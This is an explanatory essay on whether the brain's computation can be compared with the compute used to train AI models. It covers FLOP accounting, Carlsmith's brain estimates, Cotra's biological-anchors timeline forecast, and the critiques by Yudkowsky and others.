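# Can the brain's computation be compared with the compute used to train AI?

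## What is being compared

Several well-known forecasts of advanced AI rest on a comparison between the arithmetic computers perform to train an AI model and biological computation. The biological figure is an estimate of the computation that a human brain carries out, or that took place in all the nervous systems whose evolution led to it. A forecaster who accepts the comparison can use this figure as a guide to how much arithmetic a machine of human ability would need, and then ask when anyone could afford it. Part of the appeal is that computation is fairly easy to measure, while "data" and "algorithms" have no standard unit, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

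That holds for computers. It is much less clear what the unit should be for a brain.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. For example, multiplying 3.2 × 10^5 by 1.5 × 10^2 takes one FLOP. The total amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and its speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

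Manufacturers rate chips by their peak speed. Nvidia's V100, a common chip for AI work around 2020, can reach 125 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, calculates a training run's total compute by multiplying this peak speed by the chips' combined running time and the fraction of peak speed they achieved. For large training runs, that fraction is typically 30 to 50 percent because chips spend time waiting for data. OpenAI trained its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one V100 running for 2,500 days. At 30 percent of peak speed, that comes to about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

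A V100 adds and multiplies whatever numbers a program supplies, so a programmer can use its rated capacity for a weather forecast or an image classifier. FLOP are not perfectly uniform, though. An operation on 32-bit numbers is more precise than one on 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI counts each as one FLOP.

A computer can also run short of memory, not just arithmetic. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes a large brain simulation run by Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the simulation's connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimates cover only the FLOP and assume that memory and communication are adequate.

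### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It receives them mostly through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a long extension called the axon, whose tips meet other cells at junctions called synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon. At each synapse, it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down.

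Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and those changes are one of the main ways brains learn.

Most estimates of the brain's computation start by counting synaptic events, each of which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The number of events per second is the number of synapses times the average firing rate, or spikes per neuron per second. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The neuron count is fairly certain, but the synapse count is less so because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

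Firing rates are even harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average of about that. The brain's energy supply makes such a high average very unlikely. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that even an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith uses this kind of evidence to estimate an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, which doesn't include some of the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse among groups of cells.

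Programmers can use FLOPs for any arithmetic they choose, but they can't reassign synaptic events. A spike at a given synapse affects one particular neuron, by an amount that depends on the synapse's current state. A rate of 10^15 synaptic events per second therefore describes activity in one particular network, not a supply of general-purpose arithmetic like 10^15 FLOP/s.

### What a training run costs

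Most current AI models are artificial neural networks, whose design is loosely based on the description above. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number and adds up the results. These numbers are the model's parameters, and they play roughly the same role as synaptic weights. This resemblance is a large part of why the comparison with brains seems natural.

Developers set the parameters by gradient descent. A language model starts with more or less random parameters and receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, it computes a prediction of each next token. A formula combines the errors into one number, the loss L, which falls as the predictions improve. The backward pass then computes the derivative ∂L/∂w for every parameter w, which is how steeply the loss would rise if w rose slightly. Training then moves each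 parameter a small step in the opposite direction, from w to w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small number the developers choose. A large model repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

The cost of all this is easy to approximate, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of an online guide written at Google DeepMind, derives it by counting. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One gives the derivatives for a layer's own parameters. The other gives the derivatives for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in order to compute its own. Together they add 4 FLOP, so that

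training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Running the finished model takes only the forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

The rule leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in its input. For a large model, this omitted part exceeds the rest of the compute only when training texts are longer than roughly 64,000 tokens. The rule also assumes that a model uses every parameter on every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which divide their parameters into blocks and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and developers adjust it according to how good the answers are, needs separate accounting because generating the answers takes extra forward passes.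 *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds those passes to its totals.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, makes a convenient worked example because the lab published both inputs along with the model itself. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), it has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and its main phase of training used 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives

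6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP,

not counting the reinforcement learning that followed. A single V100 running at 30 percent of peak would need about 2,500 years to do that much arithmetic, even if the model fitted in its memory. Newer models cost more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the same rule.

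When a company doesn't publish its figures, outsiders have to estimate them from hardware, news reports or test scores. Epoch AI's least certain estimates, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, have an error range of about a factor of 31 in either direction. That is still narrower than the uncertainty in estimates of the brain's computation.

Training a model can take far more compute than running it once. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and needs about 10^10 to label one picture, a billionth as much. A figure for the brain in FLOP/s resembles running compute. To convert it to training compute, a forecaster has to decide how long the brain was "in training", and the possible answers range from one childhood to the whole history of animals with neurons.

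Suppose the answer is 32 years, the time to grow up that Ajeya Cotra assumed in a widely read 2020 forecast. That is about a billion seconds, and at the rates above, a brain has 10^22 to 10^24 synaptic events in that time. Training Kimi K2 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two numbers look close, but comparing them requires a way to convert synaptic events into FLOP, which this report has not given so far.

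### Three meanings of "comparable"

People who argue about whether the brain's computation is comparable with training compute can mean at least three different things by it.

People who compare the two may mean that one synaptic event equals a fixed number of FLOP, as one mile equals 1.609 kilometres. That is a strong claim. Carlsmith doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" picks out a single number, and likens the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. The number might be the FLOP/s sufficient to do the brain's tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, or to do them with a machine that engineers could actually find through training, and these three numbers may differ.

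People who describe the brain's computation in FLOP may mean only that some number of FLOP is enough to perform the tasks the brain performs, where a task is defined by which outputs should follow from which inputs. This claim doesn't assume that anything inside the brain resembles a FLOP.

Or they may mean that an estimate of the brain's computation helps predict how much compute AI developers will need. This is a claim about what particular people will manage to build with the methods and money they have, rather than about what is possible in principle.

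We can know how many FLOP are enough for a task without knowing a general exchange rate between FLOP and synaptic events. Someone who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a great many spikes, yet a computer needs only one FLOP. Dividing that one FLOP by the number of synaptic events involved would give a tiny fraction, but it would be a mistake to apply the fraction to the same person recognising a face, because the ratio depends on the task. Brains did not evolve to multiply long numbers, and they may be far closer to efficient at vision.

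The same example shows how a sufficient figure can be useless for prediction. If an engineer in 1900 had counted the synaptic events in a mental multiplication and allowed one machine operation for each, the total would have been more than enough, but it would have greatly overestimated what a pocket calculator would need.

The compute needed to run an AI system does not by itself determine the compute needed to train it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. If Carlsmith's range is right, Fugaku was fast enough to match the brain, but nobody had the necessary software, which in machine learning is produced by training.

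There are three positions on these claims. Cotra and others who forecast from biology treat the brain as a "proof of concept" for general intelligence, and think the computation that went into producing a brain helps estimate the compute needed to train a comparable machine. Critics such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reply that brains, evolution and training runs use computation so differently that a figure for one is no guide to what another will need. Carlsmith and others who defend a loose bound don't propose a rate for converting brain computation into training compute. They claim only that certain amounts of computation are probably enough, though the true requirement may be far lower and the software may be very hard to create.

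## The case for estimating training compute from biology

Attempts to predict when human-level AI will arrive from the speed of the brain predate modern machine learning. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, scaled up an estimate of the human retina's computation and concluded that about 10^13 operations per second would match a whole brain. He expected computers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, around 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023.

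Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computation is 2,000 times Moravec's, but if computers double in speed for the same price every 18 months, that difference shifts the forecast by only about 16 years. A crude estimate could therefore still give a useful date for human-level AI, provided that speed was the only thing missing.

In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra said that forecasts like Moravec's and Kurzweil's had mostly pointed to dates between 2010 and 2030 because they underestimated how hard it would be to find the brain's program, even with a computer fast enough to run it. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the compute needed to run a mind but not to produce one. Yudkowsky, who rejects both Moravec's method and Cotra's, also blames Moravec's failure on ignoring the training phase, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review of the dispute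 on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra made this more specific by asking for economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy would double in about two and a half years instead of 25.

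She considered six hypotheses, each starting from a biological quantity that she called a biological anchor. Each hypothesis's weight is her probability that the smallest workable training run would need roughly as much compute as the hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
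| Short horizon | Brain speed, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed and the size of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain speed, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain speed, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
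| None of these | All six estimates are too low | – | 10% |

(Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32 FLOP for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, and swaps their weights, which doesn't match Cotra's text.)

Kurzweil estimated that his $1,000 computer could run a mind in real time. The same computer would need about 16 million years to do 10^31 FLOP, the median estimate of training compute for the short horizon.

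### Why brains might be informative

Cotra starts from the idea that AI as capable as a human brain would be enough to transform the economy. She told Filan to picture a virtual human, a program that could do any remote job about as well and as cheaply as a person, and that a company could copy at will. She didn't think a model strictly had to be that capable, but she doubted that a far less capable one would be enough.

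That argument doesn't explain why engineers should end up anywhere near the brain's figure. For this she looked at how other machines compare with their natural counterparts. Eyes are more compact than cameras, have the equivalent of many more megapixels and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but cost far more to manufacture. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, made a brief survey of such cases and found that human technologies tend to consume 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as the natural versions, or one to three orders of magnitude more. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

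If AI follows the same pattern, an artificial system would need more computation than a brain to do the same things, but a transformative model could do without many of the brain's abilities. Cotra weighed these two considerations and settled on a model that performs ten times as many FLOP per second as the brain. The survey only weakly supports a specific number, and as Cotra acknowledged, the result depends on which measure of efficiency one picks. But it gives some reason to expect a gap of a few orders of magnitude rather than twenty.

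She also compared existing AI with animals. If the amount of computation is any guide to ability, models that use as much of it as an insect brain should be roughly as capable as an insect. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw nothing that obviously contradicted this. *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary of her work by Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, mentions an attempt by an intern, Guille Costa, to test this. Costa listed the most impressive things honeybees can do and concluded that AI systems could apparently do them as well. This isn't a strict test, and Astral Codex Ten questions whether any scale could rank a honeybee against AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft.

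Perhaps Cotra's best argument is that extrapolating from AI's past abilities would be worse than estimating from biology. A biological estimate may be off by several orders of magnitude, but it is an estimate of something measurable. A forecaster who instead plotted what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and extended the line, would have to choose what the vertical axis measures, and nobody agrees on that. Cotra told Filan that she had heard people reason from the share of jobs automated so far, perhaps 0.1 percent, to a wait of a thousand years. Others had told her that only a couple of years remained, since AI could already see, hear, move and use language.

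### From brain speed to a training run

Cotra put 65 percent of her probability on the three horizon hypotheses, which she called the neural network hypotheses. For these, she used biology to estimate how big the model should be, then used trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train.

Most of the difference between the three comes from what she called the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model must go through before its developers can tell whether a small change improved it. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately. A StarCraft player may have to finish a ten-minute game to learn whether it won, and a student working on a hard maths problem may spend an hour before looking up the answer. In natural selection, the equivalent is an animal's lifetime, by the end of which it has either reproduced or not.

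She measured horizons in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second, which is three or four words for a language model. Her short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, medium horizons from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and long horizons from 12 days to 32 years.

Her formula is

training compute = F × H × N,

where F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and N is the number of data points it needs. Here is how the long-horizon estimate works out.

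1. Cotra took the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, on the assumption that each synaptic event is worth one to ten FLOP. Multiplying by ten for the reasons above gives F = 10^16.
2. The next quantity is the number of parameters, P. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and Cotra expected a model working at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 passes a second. That allows anything from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She divided F by about 30 to get a central value of P = 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
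3. Larger models need more data. Cotra assumed N = K × P^α, with constants based on how earlier models had behaved. In a worked example she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so that a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. With P = 3 × 10^14, N comes to about 6.5 × 10^14.
4. The median long horizon is one subjective year, or H ≈ 3.2 × 10^7.

Multiplying these together gives

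10^16 × (3.2 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP,

close to her median of 10^38. Her medium and short horizons have medians of 8.8 hours and 32 seconds, and each step down divides the answer by about a thousand, to 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^32. Those are roughly 7 and 20 times the medians in her report, which she obtained by combining a probability distribution for each input instead of multiplying central values.

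An error in the brain estimate causes a more than proportional error in the training estimate. If the true brain figure is ten times higher, F and P both rise tenfold, and N rises with P. The training estimate then increases by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63.

Even so, Cotra said that the horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently current models learn. A professional StarCraft player practises for a few years, while DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 400,000 subjective years of play. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person at nearly any job involving language. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do. Gradient descent had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use, so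 she expected developers to use it to search for a model with a better learning process of its own, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection had solved the same problem in animals, and a generation of our ancestors lasted months or years. She therefore assumed by default that it could take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models was the better learner.

Cotra argued that meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020 because it cost too much. She considered a model that could master an unfamiliar video game in an hour, as a person can, and assumed that it would need to be bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's. By her formula, training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, and the result would have little commercial value. That expense makes the lack of progress compatible with her view, but it also meant that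 nobody could test the view cheaply.

A horizon could turn out shorter in several ways. People can reward each step that tends to lead to a good result, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth long before they could get a cavity. Long tasks may also split into short ones. Karnofsky's example is a model that practises adding one good sentence to an unfinished essay and can then write a whole essay by repeating the step. OpenAI used a horizon of about two minutes when it trained a system to play the game Dota, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, according to Cotra. The system beat human players largely through skill in fast combat, and its strategy over the whole game was only decent.

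A transformative model would probably have to learn some skills over seconds and others over months, so the effective horizon is an average. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q = 0.8 but 4.4 years if q = 0.2, which raises the training compute more than 100,000-fold. No one could determine q from neuroscience or from the machine learning of 2020. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

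### A childhood, a genome and evolution

The lifetime and evolution hypotheses skip the size of the model and take a total amount of computation directly from biology. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's speed by the billion seconds, or 32 years, of growing up:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

This figure was only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. Yet Cotra's table lists 10^28 for this hypothesis, 10,000 times the first figure. Epoch AI's summary explains only part of the difference, since it starts from 10^27 as though that came directly from the brain's speed. Cotra makes two separate corrections in her text.

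Her first correction multiplies 10^24 by a thousand. She had multiplied the brain's speed by only ten for the horizon hypotheses, but she gave four reasons why the lifetime estimate needed a larger correction.

- AI models already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar's games to 10,000 lifetimes of play.
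- A model that performs ten times as many FLOP per second usually has more parameters and so needs more data as well. A tenfold penalty on speed therefore becomes roughly a hundredfold penalty on training.
- Training a model seemed to her more like manufacturing something than running it, and Christiano's survey found that human technologies did worse there. They cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make than their natural counterparts.
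- Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. Developers would have to spend compute finding out how to build this in, or let the model learn it.

Cotra chose the factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily", in her words, and didn't derive it from these. She put a wide spread around it, with a long tail of higher requirements.

The second correction raises the median from 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train. Cotra reasoned that if a slightly larger run could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have done it, or at least have got much more economic value out of AI than anyone had by 2020. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, with the largest reductions at the bottom of that range. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime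 distribution.

So 10^24 FLOP comes from biology, and the remaining four orders of magnitude come from the record of machine learning, analogies with other technologies, a guess about what babies inherit, and an argument about markets. These corrections may be reasonable, but someone who cites 10^28 FLOP as the computation in a human childhood is mostly citing Cotra's judgement of how much worse AI systems were at learning than children in 2020.

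Even after these changes, she gave the hypothesis only 5 percent. She thought it could be true only if a model much smaller than the brain were enough, or if developers found a way for a large model to learn from far less data than any trend suggested. She had no strong reason to expect either.

A person also starts life with a brain that can already learn. The evolution anchor adds the compute needed for evolution to produce that ability, which Cotra estimated at 10^41 FLOP. She considered this estimate conservative and thought developers could probably improve on natural selection.

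The genome anchor lies between the two. Evolution searched among genomes rather than specifying each synapse, and the human genome holds only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Perhaps a developer could likewise search for a compact recipe that builds a large model. This hypothesis keeps the model speed of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but reduces the parameter count from 3 × 10^14 to one per byte of the genome.

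Cotra doubted that researchers would soon build a model whose parameter count was set by the size of the genome, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step instead of the usual 1 to 100. She also noted that mice have about as much genetic information as humans. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learns a new video game in an hour should have been trainable for a few million dollars instead of $200 million. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn like this, but none had succeeded by 2020.

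### Weights and dates

Cotra set the weights by starting with the hypothesis that required the most compute and working down. She was about 90 percent confident that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods, partly because AI could already recognise objects and control movement after far less computation than evolution had needed. She was 80 percent confident that the long-horizon estimate or a lower one would be enough, and called the long-horizon estimate the "naive" default because it mostly assumed that existing trends would continue. She gave the three hypotheses that required the least compute a combined weight of 35 percent.

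She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part and that most of her critics had focused on it. As a check, she gave every hypothesis the same weight. The median date hardly moved, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a good deal, because equal weights favour the lifetime anchor. This makes the check less reassuring, since Open Philanthropy most wanted to know about near-term risk.

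Turning the estimate of required compute into dates took three more assumptions. As Epoch AI and Astral Codex Ten summarise them, better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, and the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. With these assumptions, the model gave a 10 percent chance that someone could afford a transformative training run by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100.

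Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), described the draft's numbers as "very much in flux". Other defensible inputs gave quite different answers. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2 percent on conservative assumptions, 18 percent as a best guess, and 45 percent on aggressive assumptions. By February 2026 the median looked far too late, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* called a date around the 2050s no longer plausible.

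### Thirteen orders of magnitude

Cotra's medians run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, a factor of ten trillion. Better measurements of the brain would do little to narrow this range, because every hypothesis relies on the same kind of estimate of how much computation neurons perform. Revising that estimate would move all the medians in the same direction.

The medians differ because biology has no single counterpart to training. A newborn's brain already has structure that a model lacks at the start of training, so a childhood covers only part of what a training run does. Evolution covers the rest, but it also produced other species and organs, and it was not directed toward human intelligence. A forecaster therefore has to choose when training began and which of the computation since then counts. The horizon hypotheses avoid this choice only because they don't describe a biological process. They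 use an estimate of the brain's speed and take the rest from trends in machine learning, except for the argument that ties long horizons to the length of a generation.

Astral Codex Ten compares the uncorrected lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP with 10^41 FLOP and describes two possible reactions. An optimist would be pleased that the numbers are this close, since one of them could have been 5 FLOP. A pessimist would object that a range of 17 orders of magnitude hardly constrains anything.

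Cotra accepted that the range was enormous. Her full distribution, which includes the uncertainty within each hypothesis, covers about 22 orders of magnitude. But she thought it improved on the existing debate. As she described it, one camp held that brain-sized computers were already cheap and human-level AI could come any day, while another thought deep learning would never get there and human-level AI was perhaps 70 years away. The anchors gave her a reason to take the years in between seriously. When Filan asked whether using biology just gave her false precision, she answered that her uncertainty ran from roughly 10 years to 80, rather than from one year to a thousand.

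## The case that the comparison is invalid

Cotra treated her wide range as uncertainty about a quantity worth estimating. Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain's computation has so little to do with what it takes to build an AI that forecasters should discard such estimates. He also argued that working from the same wrong quantity in several different ways doesn't help.

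The essay is a fictional dialogue in which a character called Eliezer argues with Moravec in 1988, an anonymous person on the internet in 2006, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. Yudkowsky wrote all the parts, so his opponents might have answered differently. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in all areas, rather than Cotra's transformative AI, but the difference matters little to the argument.

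### What a forecaster would need to know

According to Yudkowsky, the arrival of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much compute they would need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t when

available compute(t) ≥ R(K(t)),

where K(t) is what people know in year t and R is the compute they would need to build AGI with that knowledge. Available compute rises over time, and R falls as people learn more. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that the two lines will cross, but he doesn't think anyone can say when, because only available compute has a graph.

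Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power in 2008, two years ahead of his forecast, but AGI didn't arrive. Yudkowsky compares the problem to his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the minimum IQ today.

One argument against using a biological estimate for R is that engineers use different methods from natural selection, and their knowledge changes every year. Yudkowsky grants that biology supplies one data point, the computation that natural selection needed to produce a general intelligence by its own methods.

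Scott Alexander illustrates the objection on Astral Codex Ten with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist uses its size as an anchor, estimating its diameter at 350 kilometres, about a tenth of the real figure. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long. If ships double in length every 18 years, they will reach the scientist's figure for the Moon in 2052. Alexander admits he chose the numbers to get that date. The scientist has extrapolated something easy to measure and missed that spaceflight depends on inventing rockets.

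The analogy is a little unfair to Cotra, because extra compute can sometimes make up for missing knowledge, while extra length brings a ship no closer to reaching space. As Alexander notes, a programmer who knew nothing about Go strategy could in principle search every possible game, and one who knew nothing about minds could rerun evolution. Both would take absurd amounts of compute, but they show that R has a finite value even when people know very little. Cotra was trying to estimate that value for the methods of 2020. The remaining objection is that the brain is a poor guide to it.

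### Base rates and the 20-watt brain

A character called Humbali defends Moravec more modestly, arguing that AGI is unlikely if the best supercomputers perform only 10^7 operations per second and probably already exists if they perform 10^19. Humbali thinks this gives a base rate, a starting point taken from similar cases, that a humble forecaster should return to when unsure of anything more specific.

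Yudkowsky replies that a range of twelve orders of magnitude could contain the right answer by coincidence, and that natural selection producing a brain is too unlike engineers building an AGI to supply a base rate for it. He also denies that uncertainty is a reason to favor the biological estimate in particular. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a forecaster who claimed to know nothing else might expect it to take about 50,000 more. That forecast is far more spread out than Cotra's, but few people would call it humble, because it implies roughly 99 percent confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

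Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that an AGI should also use 20 watts, or that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, already drew about 150,000 watts in the 1940s. Yudkowsky argues that if reasoning from equal use of a resource were generally valid, it should work as well for energy as for computation. Since it doesn't work for energy, the reasoning isn't generally valid.

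People reject comparing brains and AI by power consumption because they know something about how each uses energy. Neurons use it to pump ions back across their membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. People know much less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it. Yudkowsky thinks comparing computation seems more reasonable only because of this ignorance, and that anyone who learned the details would find the differences just as large.

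Karnofsky answered by describing a world in which he would take a forecast based on power seriously. Astral Codex Ten quotes his conditions in full:

- There is a reasonable way to exclude wasted power and count only what does useful computing.
- AI performance improves systematically as this useful power increases.
- AI systems have only just come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use.
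- AI is just beginning to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers could not write out as explicit rules.
- AI seemed to reach insect-like abilities at around the time it used as much power as an insect.
- No other measure has the same properties and is clearly better.

He thinks computation fits this description and power doesn't. The main reason to expect more power to help is that it allows more computation, so it makes sense to measure computation directly. He also finds it more likely that scientists can match the brain's efficiency in software than in hardware.

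This is a good answer to the charge that any resource would do, but it is less convincing as a link between machines and brains. AI's improvement with more compute shows that compute matters for AI, but AI would improve just as much if the brain's figure were a million times higher. Karnofsky needs the conditions that mention brains and insects to show where human-level ability falls on the scale, and his evidence for those is weaker. It consists of a coincidence of timing and a comparison with insects that nobody has tested much more strictly than Costa did with his list of honeybee skills.

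### Does ignorance make the two amounts unrelated?

Yudkowsky argues that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He means that if nobody knows how the brain or the first AGI uses computation, an estimate of how much one uses should hardly affect an estimate for the other.

Whether that follows depends on what the two have in common. They would at least perform many of the same tasks, and there must be some minimum amount of computation that those tasks require. Let M be the logarithm (base 10) of that minimum. Suppose the brain uses b orders of magnitude more than the minimum and the first AGI uses a orders of magnitude more, so that their totals, as logarithms, are M + b and M + a. If M, a and b are independent, and a and b are equally uncertain, the correlation between the two totals is

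Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(a)),

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. A forecaster who is unsure of the minimum by 5 orders of magnitude (one standard deviation), but of each overhead by only 2, gets a correlation of 0.86. For that person the brain is an excellent guide. With the two uncertainties swapped, the correlation is 0.14 and the brain is nearly useless.

So ignorance alone doesn't make the two amounts unrelated. Yudkowsky's argument also requires the overheads to vary much more than the minimum does, as they plausibly do for energy. Christiano's survey of natural and human designs is some evidence against that argument, because the gaps it found were finite and usually no more than a few orders of magnitude. Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that the survey made the approach feel "less mystical" to him, but he notes that its estimates span five orders of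 magnitude and that the gaps change over time. His example is solar power, where nature was far ahead a few decades ago but engineers may overtake it in the next few decades.

### Two paths

In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one reader restated the objection in terms of search. Natural selection and human research are both searches for ways to produce intelligence, but they take different paths through the possibilities and may not even lead to the same region. We therefore can't infer the compute one search needs from the compute the other used unless someone establishes a link between them, and the reader thought the people using biological anchors had the burden of establishing it.

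A second reader answered that the link was obvious, because researchers know what evolution produced and deliberately borrow from it. Deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain, as DeepMind has said explicitly. If engineers copied the brain completely, they would end up with the same design, however they got there. The first reader wasn't persuaded, because DeepMind's researchers rely on human insight, which plays no part in natural selection.

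Each reader has a point about a different anchor. If engineers copy the brain's design, the brain's speed becomes a better guide to how much compute their system needs to run. But evolution's total computation becomes a worse guide to how much compute they need to develop it, because copying lets them skip most of the search that produced the design.

AI developers may not have copied much from the brain. Artificial neurons have weights and connections, but developers set the weights with calculus, using a procedure that nobody took from observing brains. Even if brains and AI systems share a principle, that may not tell us how much computation each needs. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a telescope, which forms an image in the same way as the lens of an eye but differs from it by orders of magnitude in every way that matters.

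In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes how differently evolution and AI training are organised. Evolution changes the process that sets up a learner. Each learner starts from scratch, takes billions of learning steps in its lifetime, and dies before evolution takes a single step. Developers instead train AI models with gradient descent, which changes the model itself at every step. Pope is arguing against a different prediction about AI based on evolution, but he calls evolution "a very bad reference class" for predicting what training will produce. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of base rates.

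### Which way the error runs

An irrelevant estimate could be too high or too low, but Yudkowsky expects biological estimates of the compute required to be too high, because people keep learning methods that need less compute and rarely forget them. The anonymous person in his dialogue calculates that evolution used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain. Yudkowsky says he found figures of this kind ridiculous in 2006. He hadn't foreseen that gradient descent would become the dominant method, but he expected researchers to find something that took less compute than repeating evolution.

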